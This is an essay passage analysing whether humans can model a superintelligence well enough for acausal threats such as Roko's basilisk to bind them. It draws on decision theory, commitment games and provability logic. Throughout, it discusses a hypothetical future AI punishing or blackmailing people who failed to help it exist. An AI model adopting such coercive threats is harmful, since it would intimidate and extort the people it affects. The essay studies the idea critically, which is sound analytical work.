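# Can a human model a superintelligence well enough to judge what it would want or threaten?

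## What is an acausal threat, and why does a model of the threatener matter?

An acausal threat is a threat made without any message passing between the threatener and the target. The target works out by reasoning alone that some agent would punish it for refusing to do what the agent wants, and the agent foresees this reasoning. The two may live centuries apart, or too far apart in space for any signal to arrive. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Writers on the subject mostly assume the threatener is a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking.

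A blackmailer's letter contains the demand and the penalty, so the person who gets it can respond without understanding the blackmailer. An acausal threat comes with no message, so the target has to infer the demand and the penalty from its own model of the threatener. A model here is any representation that can be used to predict what an agent wants or does, from a rough outline to a full simulation. The target needs one to conclude that the threatener exists or will exist, that it demands something in particular, and that it will punish people who refuse. If the model is wrong, the target may be responding to a demand that nobody made.

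The claim that two agents who never meet could bind each other this way came from two older puzzles that don't involve threats.

### Newcomb's problem and the copied prisoner

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who first formulated it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already predicted her choice and left. The predictor put the million in box B only if it predicted that she would leave box A behind.

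Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act whose physical effects are best. An agent who follows it notes that box B is already full or empty and that her choice cannot change that. Let *q* be her probability that it is full. Taking box B alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so she takes both. But a good predictor will have foreseen this and left box B empty, so she typically gets only $1,000. According to LessWrong's article *Newcomb's Problem*, the theory's inventors first devised it to justify taking both boxes.

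Logical decision theory is a family of rules that the same article sums up as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." The agent chooses as if she were settling the output of her reasoning wherever it occurs, including inside other people's predictions. The family includes Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory and two earlier proposals, timeless and updateless decision theory. An agent who follows one of these rules does not hold *q* fixed while she compares her options. If her reasoning concludes "take only box B", then an accurate prediction of her reasoning reached the same conclusion yesterday, and the box is probably full. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, taking box B alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. At 99% accuracy, that is $990,000 against $11,000. Taking box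 B alone is worth more whenever *p* is above 0.5005, so with these payoffs the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss.

This doesn't require the future to cause the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both will show 7336, though neither affects the other. Someone who reads one display learns what the other will show. An imperfect predictor is like a calculator that sometimes makes mistakes, which weakens the connection but doesn't remove it.

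The second puzzle is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Two agents sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. Each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. A follower of causal decision theory defects because defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the copy does. The copy defects for the same reason, and each receives $1,000. A follower of logical decision theory recognizes that she and the copy are going through the same reasoning, so she only has to decide what that reasoning should conclude. She cooperates, as does the copy, and each receives $1,000,000. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is the same problem as Newcomb's. Defecting corresponds to taking the extra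 $1,000 in box A, and the copy's cooperation corresponds to a full box B.

An acausal threat requires the threatener to consult a representation of how its target decides. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the predictor, which consults such a representation, with an imaginary bodily lesion that makes people love smoking and separately gives them cancer. Smokers in that world get cancer more often, but the lesion contains no representation of how an agent decides, and giving up smoking doesn't lower her risk. Functional decision theory therefore recommends that she smoke. A correlation like the lesion's is not enough for an acausal threat, so it doesn't matter if people who worry about a superintelligence happen to live in worlds where one later appears.

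Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 31% of 1,071 philosophers favoured taking one box and 39% favoured taking both. Among the 48 who specialise in decision theory, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured both. Taking one box does not require accepting logical decision theory, because the older evidential theory, under which one picks the act that would be the best news, normally gives the same answer. Defenders of two boxes say that the predictor simply rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor cares only about which boxes the agent takes, not how she chooses, so any agent can get the million by predictably leaving box A alone.

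### Alice, Bob and the post of July 2010

A threat can arise when the two agents exist at different times. Suppose Alice exists now and Bob does not, but Alice is certain that he will exist later and knows his source code exactly. His program does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. What Bob would do is therefore relevant to her choice today, even though he has never communicated with her.

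The acausal part of this case is Bob's reasoning, not Alice's. Her payment comes before Bob's response and physically affects it, so even a follower of causal decision theory would have a reason to pay once certain of what the program does. But by the time Bob runs, Alice has either paid or refused, and punishing her uses up resources without changing her choice. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he wouldn't punish her, and Alice could see this in his code and keep her money. Suppose instead that Bob follows a logical decision theory and knows Alice's code as she knows his. Alice worked through Bob's reasoning to predict him, so in effect that reasoning already ran once before she chose. He can then treat "punish those who refuse" as a conclusion that shaped her decision when she reached it on his behalf. This gives him what looks like a motive for follow-through, which means actually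 punishing a target who refused rather than only seeming likely to.

All of this depends on Alice having the source code. Suppose she has only a vague idea that something like Bob might exist and might be vindictive. Her idea would then be the same whether or not the real Bob punishes anyone, so he could drop the punishment and she would still pay him the same amount. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2014, writing that a threatener would much rather have people believe in the punishment than use resources to carry it out.

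The case of Alice and Bob simplifies an argument that a user called Roko posted on 23 July 2010 to LessWrong, a community blog founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the decision theorist quoted above. Roko imagined an otherwise benevolent superintelligence that acts on humanity's considered values. It would want to exist as early as possible because it could do so much good. He suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about risks to human survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. He added that people who had thought about this argument were more likely targets, because they had a better chance of simulating the system's source code in their minds. Following the argument was therefore supposed to put a reader in Alice's position.

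*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a later LessWrong post, points out that Roko offered the thought experiment as a reason never to build a superintelligence of that kind, not as an appeal for money. When a commenter objected that threats were more likely to produce a mob with pitchforks than donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

Yudkowsky replied angrily the next day. He wrote that the only thing that could give a distant superintelligence a motive to follow through was people thinking about it in "sufficient detail" while it considered whether to blackmail them, so people should not do that. In saying this, he conceded that a good enough model of the threatener would matter. But he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try had sufficient detail, and was not sure that he had it himself. He thought the obvious policy was to accept bargains at a distance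 that benefit both sides and ignore every attempt at blackmail.

Other commenters also promptly rejected Roko's argument, according to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, an account from inside the forum written partly to defend its members. *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, a journal article on religious themes in such thought experiments, describes "uproar and anxiety" there. Both descriptions can be true, since people can reject an argument and still be upset by it, or by the fact that somebody posted it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, which led many outsiders to think the forum had accepted the argument.

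### Who models whom

People in this debate use "modelling" for both the machine's model of the human and the human's model of the machine, without distinguishing them. The machine would need the first to foresee how the human will reason, and the human would need the second to be influenced by what the machine would really do. The puzzles differ a good deal in how they supply each model.

| Case | How the chooser knows the other agent | How the other agent knows the chooser |
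|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | They share one way of reasoning, and she knows it | They share one way of reasoning, and the copy knows it |
| Newcomb's problem | The puzzle gives her the rule for filling box B | The predictor has an accurate representation of her |
| Alice and Bob | She has Bob's source code | Bob has Alice's source code |
| A person and a superintelligence | She has whatever she can infer unaided | It has whatever it can reconstruct about her |

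In Newcomb's problem, the predictor does nearly all the difficult modeling. The agent doesn't know how the predictor's mind works and doesn't need to, because the puzzle specifies its track record and the rule it uses to fill the boxes. A real person has no such rule for a superintelligence. She has to work it out by reasoning about a system she has never observed, whose builders may not have been born yet.

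Modeling a human seems much easier for a superintelligence than the reverse. A mind far above the human level might well predict a good deal about human reasoning. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, an April 2026 LessWrong post that defends the worry, suggests some ways it might do this, such as searching the written record for people who discussed the argument or simulating roughly average human minds as they think it through. But even a perfect prediction of a person wouldn't show that the person can predict the superintelligence, which would also foresee how little that person knows about it.

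### Wants, conduct and conditions

A human might know what the threatener wants, what it would do, or what its behavior depends on, and knowing one of these does not imply knowing the others. Alice could be quite sure that Bob wants her money and still have no idea whether he would punish her for keeping it, since many people want money and never rob anyone. Conversely, a driver can know what makes a speed camera flash without attributing any wants to it.

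A little arithmetic shows which of these gives a target a reason to act. Suppose that paying costs Alice *c* and that punishment would cost her *h*. Let *e* be the probability that Bob will exist, *r* the probability that he then punishes her if she refused, and *s* the probability that he punishes her even though she paid. Leaving aside for now how her policy might shape his, paying is the better choice only if

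*e* × (*r* − *s*) × *h* > *c*.

What Bob wants matters in this line only as evidence about *r* and *s*. If Alice learned that he would punish 90% of payers and 90% of refusers, she would have reason to fear him but no reason to pay, because *r* − *s* would be zero. The difference measures how much his punishing someone depends on whether they pay. It could even be negative, if Bob disliked people who pay. When *h* is very large, a small positive difference may be enough to justify paying, just as a slight edge over chance was enough for the predictor in Newcomb's problem. This is why a target may feel unable to dismiss a threat that she thinks very unlikely.

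If Bob is calculating, he has a motive to make *r* high only to the extent that Alice's choice responds to the real *r* rather than to her guess about it. *Tracking* is the degree to which the target's choice depends on what the threatener would really do. When Alice has the source code in front of her, her tracking is perfect. When someone has only read a forum post and imagined an angry machine, they have a guess, and it is unclear whether that guess is connected to the machine at all.

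### Two conclusions from the same ignorance

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that humans understand superintelligences poorly, but they disagree about what follows. On one view, this ignorance makes the threat empty. If no human can represent the threatener well enough for its real intentions to affect what the human does, the threatener gains nothing by punishing refusal, and it can tell that it gains nothing. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post for readers frightened by the subject, takes this view. It argues that a human "vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count" as simulating one, because a simulation close enough to make a specific, conditional deal with the AI would take an enormous brain, perhaps one the size of a planet.

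On the other view, people who cannot model a superintelligence have no good grounds for reassurance either, because saying that it would see no point in punishing anybody is also a prediction about what it would do and why. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* goes through the usual reasons for dismissing the threat, finds none of them decisive, and concludes that the matter is "still an open question". Few on the forum seem to share that conclusion. The post acknowledges a consensus against it, but complains that people who agree that the threat fails do not agree on why.

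The two sides rely on ignorance differently. Those who call the threat empty need to know at least that the threatener would not spend resources on a punishment that cannot influence anyone. This is much less than a full description of its mind, and it might hold for many different minds, but it is still a claim about how a superintelligence behaves and needs its own support. Those who call the question open have to show that a human's rough picture of the threatener could be connected to the real one closely enough for the threatener to care. Otherwise, they have described a gap in our knowledge without giving a reason to act on it.

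## How closely must a person's beliefs match the threatener's real intentions?

A bluff that the target believes gains the threatener as much as a real threat, and leaves the threatener better off if the target refuses. Yudkowsky made this the central point of his fullest public statement on the subject, written in 2014 and reprinted in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. He didn't rely on the objection, supported by causal decision theory, that punishing someone after the fact gains nothing. Many people, himself included, doubt that two rational agents must always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and he noted that most of their reasons also count against that objection.

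Yudkowsky saw a more serious obstacle in how much the target would have to know about the threatener. A player in a prisoner's dilemma does best by defecting while the other cooperates in the belief that she will too. Each player therefore has to know enough about the other to rule this out before cooperating. In an acausal threat, carrying out the punishment corresponds to cooperating, and quietly not doing so corresponds to defecting. A threatener would not carry out the punishment unless the target could tell whether it would. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to become such a target, even by trying.

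The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma also suggests that nobody would want to learn to read a threatener. Two players who hope to cooperate both benefit from being able to read each other, and Yudkowsky allowed that two AI systems with very good knowledge of each other might manage to cooperate. A target gains nothing by learning to read a threatener, because that ability is what would make it worthwhile for the threatener to actually punish her. Yudkowsky added that he knew of other obstacles but withheld them in case this reasoning had a flaw. Readers can't evaluate what he hasn't published, so his public case depends on this argument.

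In January 2026, a LessWrong user asked the forum for one reasonably clear reason not to worry about acausal extortion. One respondent restated Yudkowsky's argument in terms of fidelity, meaning how finely a model reproduces the mind it represents. A person would need a model good enough to distinguish a superintelligence that has to punish her to get what it wants from one that only seems to punish in her imagination. The superintelligence would also have to be highly confident that her decision depended on which of these it was. The respondent thought this was basically impossible for a human. As a rough test, he or she suggested that someone who had started building such a model would have been doing mathematics or working through a specific machine architecture, and would have to include how her own thinking affects what the machine can tell about her. In the respondent's view, informal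 philosophical reflection comes nowhere near this, and the superintelligence would know that.

The respondent also recalled an earlier exchange in which someone objected that a superintelligence might follow through even if there were only a small chance that punishing him was worthwhile. He asked whether it could really push that chance below something like 1 in 10²⁴, or one in a million million million million. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *Functional Decision Theory*, replied, "Flatly: yes." We have this reply only second-hand, and the only reason given is that a superintelligence would know that the person had no way of knowing. It may seem odd that anyone would need such an extreme bound.

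### How much tracking a real punishment needs

The necessary bound depends on what the threatener could gain and what punishing would cost it. A simple formula makes this clearer, though it is only an illustration and none of these writers uses it. Suppose the threatener must choose between a policy of really punishing targets who refuse and a policy of bluffing. Let *a* be the probability that the target complies if it would really punish, and *b* the probability that she complies if it would only bluff. Let *G* be its gain from her compliance and *k* the cost of punishing her. Real punishment is worth *a* × *G* − (1 − *a*) × *k* on average, because the threatener has to pay *k* whenever she refuses. Bluffing is worth *b* × *G*. Real punishment is therefore the better policy only if

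(*a* − *b*) × *G* > (1 − *a*) × *k*.

The difference *a* − *b* measures tracking. If the target would have made the same choice either way, *a* equals *b* and bluffing is at least as good, however large *G* is. This holds even for a threatener that follows a logical decision theory.

Suppose that 1% of targets comply with a real threat, so *a* is 0.01, and let *k* be 1. If *G* is 10, the left side of the inequality is at most 0.1, even if nobody complies with a bluff, while the right side is 0.99. Real punishment therefore can't be worthwhile for the threatener, however well people read its intentions. It could be worthwhile only if more than one target in eleven complied with a real threat. But if *G* is 1,000,000, real punishment is worthwhile as soon as *a* − *b* exceeds 0.00000099, or about one in a million.

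| Gain *G*, when *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.01 | Tracking above which real punishment pays |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.099, which is impossible because *a* − *b* cannot exceed 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.0099, so almost nobody may comply with a bluff |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10²⁴ | About 1 in 10²⁴ |

The bluffing argument is therefore very strong against a threatener who would lose a lot by carrying out the punishment, as human threateners often would. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture reprinted by RAND in 1968, describes threats as having a built-in implausibility because carrying them out hurts the threatener. A superintelligence with vast resources might lose almost nothing by punishing one person, which would remove most of this implausibility.

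However, *G* is only what one person's compliance adds to the threatener's prospects, which is much less than everything it hopes to obtain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it hopes to control a galaxy of 100 billion stars for a billion years, that one person's help raises its chance of doing so by one in ten billion, and that punishing her would use the output of one star for one second. Then *G* is still about 3 × 10¹⁷ times *k*, and tracking of around three in a billion billion would be enough to make real punishment worthwhile. If Soares's figure is read as a limit on tracking, it is well below this threshold. It would not rule out punishment in every case, because the threshold would be lower if the punishment used fewer resources or the person had more influence.

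When punishment takes few resources, the bluffing argument works only if human tracking is almost exactly zero, so it isn't enough to show that humans model superintelligences badly. Even if tracking were one in a billion, a threatener could still find it worth exploiting if the gain were large enough and punishment took few enough resources.

The target's calculation depends on a similar difference. Alice had a reason to pay only to the extent that *r*, the probability that Bob would punish her for refusing, exceeded *s*, the probability that he would punish her anyway. Myerson (2018) similarly writes about states, in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, that a threat's deterrent value is proportional to the probability of punishing an adversary who provokes you minus the probability of punishing one who doesn't. An acausal threat between calculating agents works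 only if both *a* − *b* and *r* − *s* are positive. If *a* equals *b*, a threatener whose only motive is to influence the target has no reason to punish anyone. In that case *r* and *s* are both zero, so someone who paid out of fear would be giving in to a bluff, and a target who understood this would keep her money.

### What could make tracking exactly zero

Tracking depends both on what a person can tell about the threatener and on what she does with it. Suppose she finishes her reasoning with the impression either that it would punish her or that it wouldn't. Let *u* be the probability that she thinks it would punish when it really would, and *v* the probability that she thinks so when it is bluffing. Let *x* be the probability that she complies if she expects punishment, and *y* the probability that she complies if she doesn't. A little algebra gives

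*a* − *b* = (*u* − *v*) × (*x* − *y*).

If either difference is zero, so is tracking. A refusal policy, a rule of never giving in to any threat, sets *x* and *y* both to zero. Someone who could keep to it perfectly would have no tracking even if she could read the threatener's mind. The bluffing argument instead relies on *u* − *v* being zero, which requires her to be exactly as likely to expect punishment from a bluffer as from a threatener that means it.

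The standard of exact zero can be met if a person's beliefs don't respond at all to the threatener's real intentions. A badly made barometer still responds slightly to air pressure, but a painting of a barometer doesn't, however carefully the dial is painted. Whether a person's picture of a superintelligence is more like the bad barometer or the painting depends on how the person formed it.

The case for the painting is that her picture of the threatener is coarse, so many possible minds fit it equally well. Some of them would punish her. Others match those in every respect she can represent but wouldn't punish her, because they differ in some detail beyond her understanding. If a superintelligence can let such details decide whether it punishes, it can fit her idea of a punisher perfectly and still save *k*. She would have the same thoughts in either case, so *u* would equal *v*. The respondent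 of January 2026 seems to have had something like this in mind. The argument assumes that the coarse features she can represent don't determine what the threatener does. People who think a rough outline of its reasoning is enough reject that assumption.

### What happens when others see a commitment badly

Economists have studied how much a commitment is worth when the other party sees it only imperfectly. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) uses a game in which a leader chooses S or C and a follower responds with S or C. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

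| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader chooses C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower always does best by matching the leader's choice. If she sees it clearly, the leader can commit to S, she matches it, and the leader receives 4.80. If she sees nothing, the leader chooses C, which gives the leader 1.60 more than S whatever she does. She matches that, and the leader receives only 3.20. Being seen to commit is therefore worth 1.60 to the leader.

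Now suppose that the follower sees a signal of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise eliminates the leader's advantage altogether in pure-strategy equilibria, where neither party randomises and each is certain of what the other plans to do. If the follower is certain that the leader will choose S, she will treat a signal of C as an error and choose S anyway. The leader can foresee this and switch to C without affecting her choice, which gives him 6.40. S therefore can't be part of a pure-strategy equilibrium, and the players end up at C, where the leader gets 3.20.

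The signal in this example is 99% accurate, but tracking is zero because the follower believes she already knows the answer and ignores the signal. If this result applied to acausal threats, it would greatly strengthen the bluffing argument, because a threat might have no power even over someone with a very good model of the threatener.

However, the result depends heavily on the restriction to pure strategies. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the game Bagwell analysed always has another equilibrium, in which the players randomise and the outcome is close to the noise-free one when the noise is small. Huck and Müller give the formulas for this equilibrium in their own game. If the signal is wrong with probability *ε*, the leader chooses S with probability 1 − *ε*. The follower chooses S whenever her signal shows S, and with probability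 (1 − 4*ε*)/(2 − 4*ε*) when it shows C. She has a reason to pay attention to a signal showing C because the leader occasionally does choose C, so the signal might be true.

With 1% noise, the leader's average payoff in this equilibrium is about 4.78, so the commitment keeps nearly all its value. With 10% noise, it is 4.60. The formula fails once the noise exceeds 25%, because the follower's probability would become negative. Above that level, only the outcome at C remains, and the commitment has no value.

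That 25% limit follows from the same kind of inequality as the threatener's choice between punishing and bluffing. Committing to S lowers the leader's payoff by 1.60, and moving the follower from C to S raises it by 3.20. Committing is therefore worthwhile only if the follower is at least 50 percentage points more likely to choose S when the leader has committed than when it hasn't. A signal that is wrong more than a quarter of the time can't produce so large a difference. If committing lowered the leader's payoff by only a millionth of the possible gain, a signal barely better than a coin toss would be enough.

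Huck and Müller also tried the game on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each version had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds against changing opponents. With 1% noise, the number of leaders choosing S rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. Players moved towards the outcome that Bagwell's pure-strategy analysis excludes. A classroom game is only slight evidence about a superintelligence, but it counts against treating Bagwell's result as a general law about how people respond to noisy commitments.

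Related work studies games in which observing the leader takes effort, which is closer to the position of a human who would have to think hard to work out a threatener's policy. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports that in many standard games, even a small effort to observe leaves the payoffs the same as if the follower could see nothing. This is because she won't make the effort to look at something she already expects. But commitment regains its value when the analysis allows for players who are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that commitment can also keep its full value among rational players, in a contest where the follower can put in more effort to get a more precise signal. Here too, whether it does depends on which equilibrium the players reach.

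### A commitment that nobody observes

Bagwell's reason for ignoring the signal doesn't carry over well to acausal threats. His follower ignores it because she is certain what the leader will do. A person wondering about a superintelligence is far from certain what it intends, so even a weak signal would be useful to her.

The more important difference is that the followers in these games receive a signal caused by the leader's choice, while the target of an acausal threat does not. In Huck and Müller's experiment, the leader wrote the choice on a sticker and put it in an envelope, and the experimenters wrote a signal on the outside. With 1% noise, they wrote the wrong signal only if the leader had drawn one particular chip from an urn of a hundred. A physical process therefore connected the leader's choice to what the follower read. If an acausal threatener had chosen differently, nothing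 would have travelled from it to its target to make her think differently.

A signal that is wrong half the time carries no information, so the game is the same as one in which the follower sees nothing, and the leader loses its advantage in both pure and mixed strategies. Economics therefore supports the bluffing argument if a person's guess about the threatener is wholly unconnected to its real policy, but not if the guess is merely very bad, because van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium can survive on whatever information remains when the leader gives up little enough by committing.

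Two calculators display the same sum without being wired together because both carry out the whole addition. A defender of the worry can fairly argue that a person's inference could likewise be connected to the machine's policy without any message passing between them. But a person who guesses that some future machine "would probably punish people" has not carried out the reasoning by which the machine decides between punishing and bluffing. To establish a connection, the defender has to show that the person's rough reasoning would have reached a different conclusion if the machine's had.

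The threatener also has an advantage over the leader in Bagwell's game. The leader loses something every time it commits, whereas a threatener loses something only when someone refuses and has to be punished. If every target were certain to comply, a threatener who meant to punish would do as well as one who was bluffing, because neither would have to punish anyone. A real threat could then persist even if nobody could tell it from a bluff. Economists usually set such ties aside. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the study of noisy commitments to any number of players, and they stress that their positive result depends on generic payoffs, meaning payoffs without such coincidences. Any chance of a refusal, however small, makes bluffing the better choice. Most people who have heard Roko's argument have not given their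 money away, so it is hard to see how a threatener could count on everyone complying.

### Targets whom a threat cannot reach

A person may be safer from a threat if they know less about it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a study of bargaining and deterrence, Schelling (1980) points out that a threat fails if the threatener can't communicate it to its target. Criminals can't frighten a witness into false testimony if he is in custody and can't receive instructions about what to say. Schelling notes that this is true even if the witness could work out for himself that they would punish him. Likewise, a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home.

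In Schelling's example of the secret ballot, it is the threatener who lacks information. A voter who can't prove how he voted can't show that he complied with a threat, so any punishment would be unrelated to his vote (in the notation used for Alice, *r* equals *s*). A person probably can't rely on this protection against a superintelligence, which might be able to reconstruct what she did in some detail. But like the witness in custody, she may still be protected by not knowing enough about what the threatener wants for the threat to guide her.

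Not receiving a threat protects a person only if the threatener knows it wasn't received. If the threatener wrongly thinks the threat has arrived, it may commit itself and then have to carry the threat out, which hurts both parties. Schelling therefore recommends that soldiers facing a riot behave impassively, so that the crowd can see its threats aren't getting through. He also warns that disbelief must be apparent before the threatener commits itself, because being out of town when the messenger arrives doesn't help if the threat is already binding.

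A superintelligence that models humans well should have little trouble with either condition. It could consider how little a person knows before choosing any policy towards her. Its understanding of people can protect them in this respect, although it is often given as a reason to fear a superintelligence. A less capable threatener would be more likely to overestimate what its targets had understood and punish them by mistake.

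Schelling also distinguishes a threat from evidence that the threatener is committed to carrying it out. A man can say over the telephone that he has a loaded gun, but that doesn't prove he has one. The RAND lecture lists four ways to make a threat plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing to be irrational. A human blackmailer can show his victim any of these, but a threatener that doesn't exist yet can't, so its target has only her own model of it to go on.

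This puts her in a better position than most of Schelling's targets. The racketeer's customer has to avoid someone who is looking for him, but an acausal threat could reach her only through her own reasoning about the threatener. The usual advice is therefore not to try to model the threatener. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* argues that if some unusual case did carry a risk, thinking about it would presumably do harm, and if none does, worrying about it is mostly a waste of time. The respondent of January 2026 agreed, saying that for a human at present such an attempt would be "all downside". She can follow this advice without proving that a good enough model is beyond human reach, because she has no use for one.

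The user who asked the question wasn't fully reassured. He worried that he had already thought deeply enough about this to become a target, and that a high-fidelity model might not be necessary. Whether a much simpler model would be enough needs a separate argument. But how long a person has worried is not a good measure of how much danger she is in. Fear may make her more likely to comply with a real threat, but it will also make her more likely to comply with a bluff, for the same reason. Both *a* and *b* then rise, and she is no better at telling a real threat from a bluff.

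## Is a simple outline of its reasoning enough?

Defenders of the worry can concede that no human could simulate a superintelligence and argue that nobody needs to. The April 2026 LessWrong post that calls the question open takes this position. Its author argues that whether a superintelligence punishes people who refuse depends on only a small part of its mind, the argument for punishing them, and that anyone who has understood Roko's argument has already followed that part. If this is right, having only a coarse picture of the machine doesn't help a person, because a machine that means to punish and one that is bluffing would have to differ in something she can represent.

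Andrew Critch, who studies the logic of agents that reason about each other, also thinks detailed simulation is unnecessary, though he doesn't think clear reasoning supports fear of such threats. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes a passage in which he considers two distant civilisations that want to reach an agreement. If they simulate each other, each simulation has to include the other civilisation's simulation, and so on without end. Each could instead write out an argument about the other, which can refer to itself without an endless regress and takes much less computing. The passage was included to calm people, but one anxious reader commented that it made the subject scarier, presumably because arguing about what a machine might do sounds much easier than simulating it.

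A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of acausal trade took the idea further. Two agents could share a small "contract", a computation that each allows to control some narrow part of its behaviour. The result is the same whoever runs it, just as 23 + 17 is always 40, so neither agent has to know much else about the other. Another participant asked how anyone could tell that a giant, messy agent would follow the contract instead of laughing at whoever had wasted resources on it. The first replied that each party only has to follow the contract, which has to reason about the whole class of agents that might use it. But he had already accepted that an agent's own reasons for running a contract determine whether it has any influence. It is therefore easier to work out what the contract recommends than whether a particular machine obeys it.

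### Proofs about proofs

Mathematical logic has an exact version of an argument that two parties can make about each other without an endless regress. It starts from a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, which consists of axioms about whole numbers and rules for deriving other statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The notation ⊢ *x* means that the system proves *x*.

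Logicians can encode statements and proofs as numbers, so a system about numbers can also express claims about its own proofs. The formula □*x* is the claim, written inside the system, that a proof of *x* exists. Two facts about □ are enough for what follows:

- Necessitation: if ⊢ *x*, then ⊢ □*x*. Once a proof exists, the system can check it and so prove that it exists.
- Distributivity: ⊢ □(*x* → *y*) → (□*x* → □*y*). Anyone who has a proof of "if *x*, then *y*" and a proof of *x* can put them together to get a proof of *y*.

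The system does not prove □*x* → *x* for every *x*, even though this formula means only that *x* is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, if ⊢ □*x* → *x*, then ⊢ *x*. The system can therefore prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true only when it can prove *x* anyway.

Payor's lemma, discovered by James Payor, is related to this theorem but much easier to prove. It states that if ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then ⊢ *x*. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains it by letting *x* stand for "everyone in the group cooperates". He calls the group trustworthy if □*x* → *x* holds, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. This may not hold, because a verifier can have bugs and people can misunderstand themselves.

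| Line | Statement | Why it holds | What it means for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊢ *x* → (□*x* → *x*) | If *x* is true, then "if anything at all, then *x*" is true | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy |
| 2 | ⊢ □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*) | Necessitation and distributivity, applied to line 1 | If it provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy |
| 3 | ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* | This is the lemma's assumption | If it is provably trustworthy, it cooperates |
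| 4 | ⊢ □*x* → *x* | Line 2 leads to the first half of line 3 | The group is trustworthy |
| 5 | ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) | Necessitation, applied to line 4 | The group is provably trustworthy |
| 6 | ⊢ *x* | Line 5 supplies what line 3 requires | The group cooperates |

The proof ends after six lines and doesn't require any member to imagine the others imagining her, though it looks circular because the members cooperate on the strength of verifying that cooperation, if verified, would be real. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a LessWrong post, contrasts the two results as strategies. Agents using Löb's theorem arrange things so that believing in a good outcome makes it happen, while agents using Payor's lemma arrange things so that trusting in the outcome makes it happen.

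Lines 1 and 2 hold for any statement, and line 3 introduces everything specific to the group. The lemma shows what happens in a group that satisfies line 3, but not that any group does. If *x* is instead "the target pays, and the threatener would punish her if she refused", the target is a member of the group, and her own conduct helps decide whether line 3 holds. If she would refuse whatever anyone proved, *x* is false. A system that proves only truths then can't prove line 3, because it would have to prove *x* as well. A person can check all six lines without becoming someone who pays because of them. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* made the related point that understanding a decision theory in depth is different from running on it.

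### Programs that cooperate on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applies this kind of reasoning to programs that read each other's source code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Earlier writers had shown that a program can safely cooperate with an exact copy of itself and defect against everything else, but two such programs would defect if one had an extra space in its code. A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy what it does, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever.

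Barasz and colleagues' alternative, FairBot, looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If Peano arithmetic proves nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. When two FairBots meet, the outcome is less obvious, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Let *A* be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and *B* be "the second cooperates with the first".

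1. The second program cooperates if it finds a proof of *A*, and the first does so if it finds a proof of *B*. So ⊢ □*A* → *B* and ⊢ □*B* → *A*.
2. It follows that if both *A* and *B* have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" contains a proof of each, so ⊢ □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
4. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ *A* and *B*.

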